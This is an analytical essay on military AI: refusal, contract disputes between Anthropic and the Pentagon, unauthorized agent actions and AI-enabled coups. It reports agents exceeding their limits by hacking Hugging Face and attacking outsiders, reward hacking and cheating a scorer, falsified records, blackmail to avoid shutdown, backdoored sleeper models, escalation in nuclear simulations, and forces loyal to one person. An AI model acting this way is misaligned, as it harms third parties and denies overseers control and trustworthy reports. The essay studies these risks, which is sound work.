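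The dispute was about uses that nobody had listed in advance. If the supplier has to approve each one, the military must pass another check on top of those it already has. Waiting days for approval might do no harm in peacetime, but a missile attack would leave only minutes. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." The official meant that a commander cannot stop to negotiate in the middle of an operation, which is the always requirement applied to a contract.

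Anthropic's case resembled the never requirement. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He argued that current systems were not reliable enough and would endanger American troops and civilians. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons under President Biden, told the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable supplier and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology.

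An earlier episode had added to the Pentagon's mistrust. In January 2026 the US military captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic employee asked the contractor Palantir what part Claude had played. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that it expressed concern.

The contract terms may have restricted less than the argument suggested. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argues that the companies' "red lines" set a very low bar because they concentrate on extreme cases, such as weapons without any human involvement, and draw attention away from software that helps people find, rank and check targets. Anthropic's terms had not stopped the military from using Claude to analyze intelligence and plan operations. If Dorsey is right, these terms would seldom cause a refusal in current operations, and would matter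 most in an AI-operated force, where no person selects the target.

### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. They also threatened to label it a "supply chain risk", which would bar its products from defense contracts. Amodei refused, and Hegseth announced the designation that day. He issued the formal decision on March 3, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

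Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled for the company on the designation made under a provision of the law governing the armed forces. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found this designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

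The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. It also held that the 2018 law does not require the supplier to have hostile intentions, though the dissenting judge disagreed.

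The majority accepted two of the four sources of refusal, the model's own behavior and the company's terms, as grounds for exclusion. It also gave weight to Anthropic's continuing influence over the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government users, after delivery. But the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

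The ruling is weak evidence about how Claude would behave in combat. The court asked only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, and it read ambiguities in the law in the government's favor. The refusals in the record concerned questions at one agency, and Anthropic later resolved them. The California court and the D.C. Circuit applied different laws, so their decisions do not directly contradict each other.

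Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reported in October that the company argued the decision exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in an October 20 filing. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards, and that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The government argued in its November 18 reply that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

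Excluding a supplier also has an operational drawback. The Pentagon removed a possible source of refusal by giving up the system, and by November Anthropic's models had come off defense platforms, with exceptions for some intelligence work. A force that depends on one supplier's model loses it whether the supplier withdraws or the government bans the supplier.

### Contracts that cover the model's behavior

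OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed in 2026 to provide the Pentagon with their technology for classified work. Officials had said in February that the three companies accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. Such a clause stops a company from objecting to a lawful use, but its model would still refuse the same requests unless the military received a different version. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 percent of the veterans' queries.

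The Intercept reported that the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" in a draft contract. OpenAI says it rejected the wording.

A clause that caps only the overall refusal rate would serve only the always requirement, because that rate does not separate lawful requests from forged or illegal ones. A supplier could satisfy it by making the model less likely to refuse any request, which would let through more of both. To cover the never requirement as well, a contract would need separate targets for how often the model declines requests it should carry out and how often it complies with requests it should decline. The supplier could not then meet one target simply by sacrificing the other, although the two sides would still have to agree on which requests the model should decline.

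### Does refusing a question predict refusing an order?

Almost all the public evidence on refusal comes from requests for information or analysis. An order to use a weapon differs in ways that could make refusal more or less likely.

Refusal could be less likely in a military system because the model would have more information about who was asking. A public model cannot tell a soldier from a terrorist, so its developer has reason to make it cautious with both. A military system could be told that its users are authorized, and its developer could train it accordingly. Orders may also contain fewer of the words that trigger refusals. An instruction to commit a certain missile to a certain prepared option mentions neither killing nor explosives. The model might carry it out without objecting, but it would have no facts to judge whether the order was lawful.

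In the Vals tests, a model that reports "human below" is answering a simple question about a picture, even if a strike follows. An AI-operated force could divide an attack into many such steps, none of which looks like a decision to kill. This would make refusals rarer, but it would also remove whatever protection they offered against an unlawful attack.

Vals AI notes that models typically refuse to make the strike decision themselves, so its researchers did not ask them to. A model that answers every question about targets may still decline a request to fire. Tests made up of separate questions would also miss a refusal like that of Opus 5.5, which came only after the model had seen the results of its earlier answers.

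The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that an AI system that refused questions at one agency might also refuse during active operations. This inference is fair as a warning that the tendency exists, because the same training shapes both kinds of response, but it does not show how often a system would refuse in operations. DeepSeek R1 refused about 20 times as often in one set of military questions as in another, so the refusal rate from either set is weak evidence of how often a model would refuse orders, which differ from both sets in form and consequences.

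## Unauthorized action: when AI systems go beyond their orders

An AI system that carries out every lawful order can still do things that nobody ordered. Suppose a commander orders an AI-operated drone unit to destroy a bridge. The mission could end in an unauthorized action in four ways.

An AI-operated unit could use forbidden means to pursue the goal it was given. If its own drones cannot reach the bridge, for example, it could send them through a neutral country's airspace or take control of another unit's missiles, though nobody approved either method.

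An AI-operated unit might misread an order. Suppose a commander wants only a bridge destroyed, but the order mentions stopping the enemy from crossing the river. The unit might then sink a passenger ferry as well.

An AI-operated unit can learn the wrong objective in training. For example, if every bridge in its exercises had trucks on it, the unit may learn to attack trucks instead of bridges. When ordered to destroy a bridge, it could then leave the bridge standing and follow a convoy into a village.

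An enemy could deceive a drone unit with a forged order or false images, or take control of its software, and cause the drones to destroy a bridge full of refugees.

Codes and locks work best against forged orders, because they test whether an order came from higher command. They do much less when the order is genuine, because the weapon is then unlocked and the AI system may still use forbidden means, misread the order or pursue the wrong objective.

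### The Patriot shootdowns and systems that learn

Automated weapons attacked the wrong targets and failed to fire at real threats long before modern AI. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites two failures of the Patriot missile defense system. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from firing at an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members.

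In 2003, a Patriot crew authorized to shoot down enemy missiles, but not to fire on its own side, shot down an allied Tornado jet. The system's computer had the right objective, but it had misclassified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew relied on that classification.

Accidents like these led to decades of investment in testing. CNAS judges that testing has worked reasonably well for conventional software, because engineers can trace its rules. Testing is less reassuring for a machine-learning system, which may have learned the wrong objective.

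Training can go wrong even when it seems to succeed. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system earns the reward without doing the task. In another experiment, researchers correctly rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, but during training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end.

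The paper's military version of this problem is a system that has learned to win battles but gives no weight to the risk of escalation. Such a system differs in three ways from one that is merely unreliable. First, improving it can make matters worse, because a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will get better at finding them. Second, it may pass every test if the wrong objective and the right one lead to the same behavior during testing. Third, its errors tend to add up because they all push in the same direction.

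An adversary can create the same problem on purpose. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, then act harmfully. These models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behavior. A commander whose system suddenly attacked the wrong target might find it hard to tell sabotage from bad training.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

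The best-documented case of AI agents exceeding their orders dates from July 2026 and involved computer attacks, not weapons. OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a supplied piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were authorized to attack only that software. They were supposed to work separately, with no internet access.

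The agents crossed each of these limits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorized channels, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

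This was mainly a case of forbidden means. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were impossible because of flaws the test's developers had not noticed. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some looked for ways to cheat.

The two reports describe the cheating differently. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver of the incident, while METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. Both can be partly right. Many agents already had the correct flag but reasoned that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

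Some agents had identified the limit, so misreading the order does not explain much of this. In the reasoning these models write out before they act, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then cited the goal of finding a solution. Developers can therefore teach a model to recognize a limit without making it respect that limit.

Another agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover real targets. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued. A missile crew would have checked such a message against codes, but the agents had no way to authenticate an order and had not been trained to distrust one another. An enemy who could post on the board might have had the same success, though none was involved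 in this case.

The agents also developed something like a chain of command. METR found that one agent, which nobody at OpenAI had put in charge, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others.

Some agents refused to take part. One called the break-in "clearly unethical", and others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals did not stop the attack, and by the afternoon of July 11 the roughly 700 attackers made up the vast majority of agents using the board. Nobody had ordered agents to sabotage each other's work either, even if the motive looks better.

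OpenAI traces part of the behavior to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. Agents given the goal of solving the exercise had in effect learned to get the score instead. OpenAI also believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together.

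The case illustrates how meeting the always requirement can make the never requirement harder to meet. An army wants units that keep going when the first plan fails, communications drop out or a route closes. But training a system to work around obstacles may also teach it to work around safeguards. OpenAI now rewards its models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. But a military system that applied such training too broadly might abandon a difficult but lawful mission.

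There is strong evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of why. METR based its account on an archive of the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records that METR evaluated.

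OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigation covered July 7 to 13, which excludes the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

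OpenAI was slow to realize what had happened. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. In a conventional war, an unauthorized strike could provoke retaliation within a week, before the commander knows who fired.

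### Attacks in other security tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behavior when it ran a security challenge 122 times across several models. According to results quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project, which outside programmers maintain and anyone may use. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

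The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so they did not have to escape from anything. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The agents were authorized to solve the challenge and use the internet, but not to attack outsiders. According to IT Brief UK, the institute explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective and tried routes its operators did not expect. This suggests that the agent more likely used forbidden means than misread its order. The difference matters to an army because a clearer description of the permitted targets would help prevent a misreading but might do nothing about a system that recognizes a limit and crosses it.

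Willison's point makes this less surprising but no less relevant to the military. Commanders routinely give units more reach than a mission needs and rely on them not to use all of it. An artillery battery can hit the town beside its target, and only its orders and its crew's judgment keep it from doing so. An AI system that uses whatever access it has would need every limit spelled out or physically enforced.

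GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in independent tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and attempted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others depend on, against people who maintain open-source projects.

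Astra also scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, so greater ability did not keep it within its orders. This fits CNAS's argument that improving a misaligned system can make its failures worse, because the harm from an unauthorized action depends partly on whether the action succeeds.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In the incidents above, the agents lacked permission for what they did. An AI system can also be dangerous when people give it broad permission and it uses that permission with little restraint. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested this in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in simulated crises, loosely modeling the two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

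Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, the two leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities. Payne had given each option a number, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions. Each leader also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

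The paper uses the 95 percent figure for two different things. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes alerts and threats and does not require using a weapon. In another, it is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher.

Even the second figure can include threats as well as actual use, because two of the options above 450, a demand for surrender with cities targeted (850) and a final warning (950), are only threats. Payne records three occasions on which a player threatened strategic attack when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. Simulated nuclear use was still very common, but 95 percent may be somewhat too high.

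The results for each model, as a percentage of the games it played, are:

| Model | Signaling or higher | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice through simulated accidents, after choosing the final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. It had described those strikes as "controlled" and limited to military targets. So a decision-maker's restraint protects against disaster only if the forces do exactly what it chose.

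No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they selected 45 times, about 7 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. In games without one, it reached 450 only 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won 75 percent. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have overestimated its restraint.

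Payne had made the models heads of state with authority to use nuclear weapons, and no superior had forbidden them to do so. Under the definitions used for nuclear command, a model that orders a strike in this role has not taken an unauthorized action. The closer comparison is Eisenhower's advance permission, where the danger was that a loyal general such as LeMay would be too quick to use authority he really had. The way to guard against a decision-maker with little restraint is to give it narrower authority, or none.

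The scenarios also encouraged escalation. Players in one read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and players in another read that "all options must be considered". A side usually won by gaining enough territory, and no victory condition took deaths into account. Using nuclear weapons was therefore a reasonable strategy for a model optimizing only to win.

Payne replies that the same scenarios produced very different behavior from different models, so the wording cannot have determined the outcome. This is a good argument that the wording does not explain the differences between models, but a weaker one that it does not explain their high overall level of nuclear use, because all three faced the same incentives. He did not run the same games with people, although he cites an earlier experiment in which language models playing a US–China crisis were significantly more aggressive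 than national security experts. He also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios are deliberately artificial, and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### Contrived tests and limited weapons

Critics make a similar complaint about many tests of AI misbehavior. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models worked in a simulated company and could read its email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and could blackmail him to prevent its shutdown. Leading models regularly blackmailed him. Critics called the setup unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a real system would be unlikely to face so many things prompting it to misbehave at once. CNAS accepts that misbehavior has so far been more severe in experiments than in ordinary use.

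It answers that misbehavior in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that such failures limit what developers can promise about less contrived ones. This is persuasive for the never requirement, where a single failure may be too many, but it is weak evidence of how often a deployed system would fail. CNAS adds that war is full of deception and unfamiliar situations, and that adversaries will try to disrupt AI systems. An enemy who learned which situations made a system misbehave could try to create them. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and behave better, so a test can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

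The incidents of July 2026 weakened the objection. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but they attacked a real company, Hugging Face, and nobody had designed the test to tempt them into doing so. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) treats the incident as a real-world case of misalignment. It also cites a METR finding that at least one in six of leading models' successes on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. The commentary appeared on July 27, a month before the detailed reports, and describes the attack simply as a search for the test's answers. METR's later account of the motive is better supported, but both accounts describe agents breaking the rules to pass.

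A stronger objection is that fielded systems are more limited. A drone's targeting software has no general ability to break into computer networks, and a military can restrict what a language model may access. OpenAI had left off many of its usual protections during the ExploitGym tests. In a later test, it found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That reduction is important, but one agent started the main message board and the others built on its work, so a force of many cooperating agents could still fail badly if a few of them broke the rules.

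CNAS replies that militaries will be under pressure to remove the limits. A system that analyzes intelligence well is more useful with access to more of it, and a good planning system is more useful when connected to the command network. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Limits can also fail, as they did for OpenAI's agents. Barriers outside the model can still stop many unauthorized actions if they hold against a system trying to get past them.

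Developers cannot solve the problem simply by training military models the way they train civilian ones, which they mostly teach to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military system may have to keep secrets from some of its own users, deceive an enemy and help to kill, but only when it has authority to do so. Teaching a model these exceptions is harder than teaching it the rules. Anthropic has found that models that learn to cheat in one setting can become more inclined to sabotage and deception in others, and something similar might happen to a model that learns to deceive an enemy. CNAS notes that researchers have done little to study whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

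## One commander, and forces that cannot question the order

Codes, locks and well-trained AI systems guard against actions that nobody ordered, but not against a reckless order from the one person entitled to give it. Human forces have offered some protection against such an order, because other people have to carry it out and a few of them might object. An AI-operated force could remove that protection or strengthen it, depending on how its designers built it.

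### Sole authority

In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service primer, the president may ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command.

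Sole authority grew out of policy and habit more than legislation. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Hiroshima, and the Federation of American Scientists finds strong signs that President Truman had no part in issuing it. Truman took charge of nuclear use that August, and a 1948 National Security Council paper left the decision to the president. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to hold this power, and that history had given it to him.

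The arrangement serves "never" because no general may start a nuclear war on his own judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who can start nuclear war* counts it among the measures meant to stop rogue commanders. It also serves "always" because the president does not have to wait for someone who may be dead or opposed. But "always" also requires forces to carry out a lawful but unwise order, so much depends on the president's state of mind. The Federation of American Scientists mentions Nixon's heavy drinking before he resigned, and Reagan's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office. In a poll published in 2023, 61 percent of Americans said they were uncomfortable with sole authority.

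The war against Iran revived the argument in 2026. On April 7, President Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) called on officials and lawmakers to act as a check.

### What officers may check, and when they must disobey

Everyone in the launch chain can check that an order is authentic. Far fewer people can check that it is lawful.

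US service members must obey lawful orders. The penalty for disobeying one can reach dishonorable discharge and five years' confinement in peacetime, and death in wartime. They must also disobey unlawful orders, but military law favors obedience when an order's lawfulness is in doubt. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for US military trials, subordinates may infer that an order is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. This inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying such an order is no defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. The judge gave the jury that standard in the court-martial of Lieutenant William Calley for the My Lai killings.

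A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners can plainly see that the order is unlawful, but the lawfulness of a nuclear strike depends on circumstances that the soldier may not know. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told the Federation of American Scientists that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. Planners would have to show that the strike would save those Americans.

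The people who might know enough to question the order work at the command center that takes the president's call and at Strategic Command. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, said that if a president had called unprompted wanting to use nuclear weapons, he would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital interests were at stake. If not, he thought the right response was to ask the president for more information before saying no. With no missiles on the way, the officers would not have to hurry. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to an outright refusal.

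Launch crews see only the short coded order. Feaver told senators that they presume orders from competent authority to be legal.

An incoming attack would also put senior officers under time pressure. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate. Weaver worries little about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day, but he sees much less protection against one who becomes erratic during a war, when the president's military powers are widest and a legal case for a strike is easiest to make.

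### Hering's question and the 2017 hearing

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to launch Minuteman missiles. He asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, said that launch officers did not need to know, and later discharged him.

Hering had not refused an order. He had found a real gap, because the codes confirm who gave an order but not that person's state of mind. The Air Force also had a point, since an officer underground could not have assessed the president's sanity in the few minutes available. But it removed Hering for suggesting that his obedience might have conditions. If it treated other doubters the same way, it kept the officers least likely to hesitate.

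Senior officials have sometimes tried to add a check. In 1974 James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary, told military officials to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Milley told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if an order came. Officers were not obliged to follow either instruction, and neither man could lawfully have stopped a valid order. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, argue that relying on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable and constitutionally harmful.

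The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took up the subject in November 2017. Kehler testified that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have told the president that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Feaver said that a president acting when no attack was under way would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow him down. Senator Ed Markey replied that the country should not trust generals to be the check on a president.

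Days later, General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told a conference in Halifax, Canada, that he would tell a president if an order was illegal. He expected that the president would then ask what would be legal and that the two of them would work out other options.

Both generals were describing a negotiation, which requires a president who listens. A contributor to the Los Angeles Times doubts, in *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026), that an officer's refusal could stop a determined president willing to fire and replace anyone in the way. Nobody has tested either view, because no president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945.

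### Bills that would add a second person

Two bills in the current Congress would limit what a president can order alone. Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act several times since 2017, most recently in January 2025. It would bar federal funds for a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The bill counts a strike as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed that a nuclear strike has already hit the United States or an ally. On this wording, a president could not launch while enemy missiles were still in flight unless Congress had declared war and authorized the strike.

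Representative Scott Peters's bill, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), takes a narrower approach. It would require the defense secretary to certify to five congressional leaders, within the seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was valid and legal. The certification could arrive minutes before the launch, and Congress would not vote.

Peters's bill makes exceptions for declared wars, for responses to a nuclear attack, and for cases where early-warning systems have detected a missile heading for the United States or an ally. The last exception does not require the missile to be nuclear, or anyone to confirm that it exists. A conventional missile fired at South Korea might be enough, and so might a false alarm like the one the training tape caused in 1979. The bill could therefore drop the second opinion in the cases where a president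 is most likely to be acting on a mistake.

Neither bill has left committee. The Lobby News' *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* shows no step after the House referred the Markey–Lieu bill to its committees. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an opinion piece, counted 26 co-sponsors in the House, seven in the Senate, and no hearings. PolicySoup's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* lists the Peters bill as in committee. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 8902* (2022), has already lapsed. It would have required the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

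The Federation of American Scientists doubts that any of these proposals would work well. It is unresolved whether Congress may limit the president's power in this way, and a veto held by an unelected official could be unconstitutional. If that official is the defense secretary, the president has picked the person who is supposed to restrain him. The official might also be dead or unreachable when an attack comes, or might disagree with the president. The organization concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, and it counts this as a reason to eliminate them.

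Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, defends the Markey–Lieu bill because it would entitle officers to reject a first-strike order that came without proof of authorization from Congress. Officers now have to decide whether a strike is necessary and proportionate, but under the bill they could simply check whether a document exists. A machine could do that too, much as it checks a code.

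### How much depended on cooperation

Replacing people with obedient machines removes a check only to the extent that people were providing one, and missile crews provide very little. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes launch the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the launch could go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. Four officers could stop it, but only if each belonged to a different crew.

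If each officer independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, both members of a crew turn their keys 81 percent of the time, and the squadron fails to launch only about 0.55 percent of the time. If the order is so shocking that each officer has a 50 percent chance of refusing, the squadron still launches 37 percent of the time. The United States has nine such squadrons, so if all of them received that order, at least one would launch about 98 percent of the time. An aircraft can also launch the missiles if the underground centers are out of action.

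The system's designers had therefore already limited the effect of one crew member's refusal. Putting AI systems in the launch centers would weaken the human check on a launch order much less than automating the command center, where officers take the president's call and can ask him what is going on. Software that verified the president's identity, turned his choice into a message and sent it would remove the people best placed to object, even though it would look like a clerical improvement.

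Conventional forces depend on cooperation far more than nuclear forces do. The Los Angeles Times article contrasts the Iran war, which took advance planning by many civilian and military officials, with a nuclear order that could take minutes. A leader who wants to send troops against his own legislature needs drivers, pilots and infantry to take part for days, in places where they can see what they are doing. AI would make the most difference in that kind of operation.

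### Forces loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this danger in detail. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has limited what leaders can do. Davidson and his colleagues consider AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, including robots that could fully replace soldiers, and note that many researchers and industry leaders think such AI plausible within five or ten years. A military that used it would no longer need many people to cooperate.

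They describe three ways this could help somebody seize power. AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader, or secretly loyal to somebody else, such as the head of the company that built them. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

Open loyalty could arise without anybody planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tension with a rival rises. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander in chief. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then sometimes obey him over the law. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Davidson said that current law might allow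 the military to program its robots simply to follow the commander in chief.

A coup can succeed without the whole army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters have to convince them that everyone else has already accepted the new government. This is why plotters capture radio stations. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

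This is a problem for a fail-safe design. A force that holds its fire when in doubt is less likely to carry out an unlawful strike, but it will also stand by while a disloyal tenth of its units surrounds the legislature. To stop the disloyal units, the others would need orders from someone whose authority the plotters dispute, or they would have to fight on their own judgment, without authorization.

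Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups. They also propose that military orders pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto, so that nobody controls enough AI systems to take over alone. Militaries, they add, should buy from several independent suppliers. Letting AI sometimes refuse a commander would be a large change, because military AI today is designed to follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal.

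### Does the argument hold?

Human refusal is a weaker safeguard than the language of Forethought's report suggests. The report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and enough soldiers went along with each. Military training and the penalties for disobedience push soldiers towards compliance. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, which the report attributes to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their confidence that other soldiers share it. The check therefore comes from institutions that took a long time to build.

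But counting refusals understates their effect, because a leader who expects his troops to refuse may never give the order. He also cannot safely ask them beforehand, because any colonel he asks might report him. With a private copy of the AI system that operates his forces, he could test an order without that risk. He could change the justification until the system complied, then send the order to the real force. Davidson and his colleagues warn that military leaders could use AI to craft such justifications.

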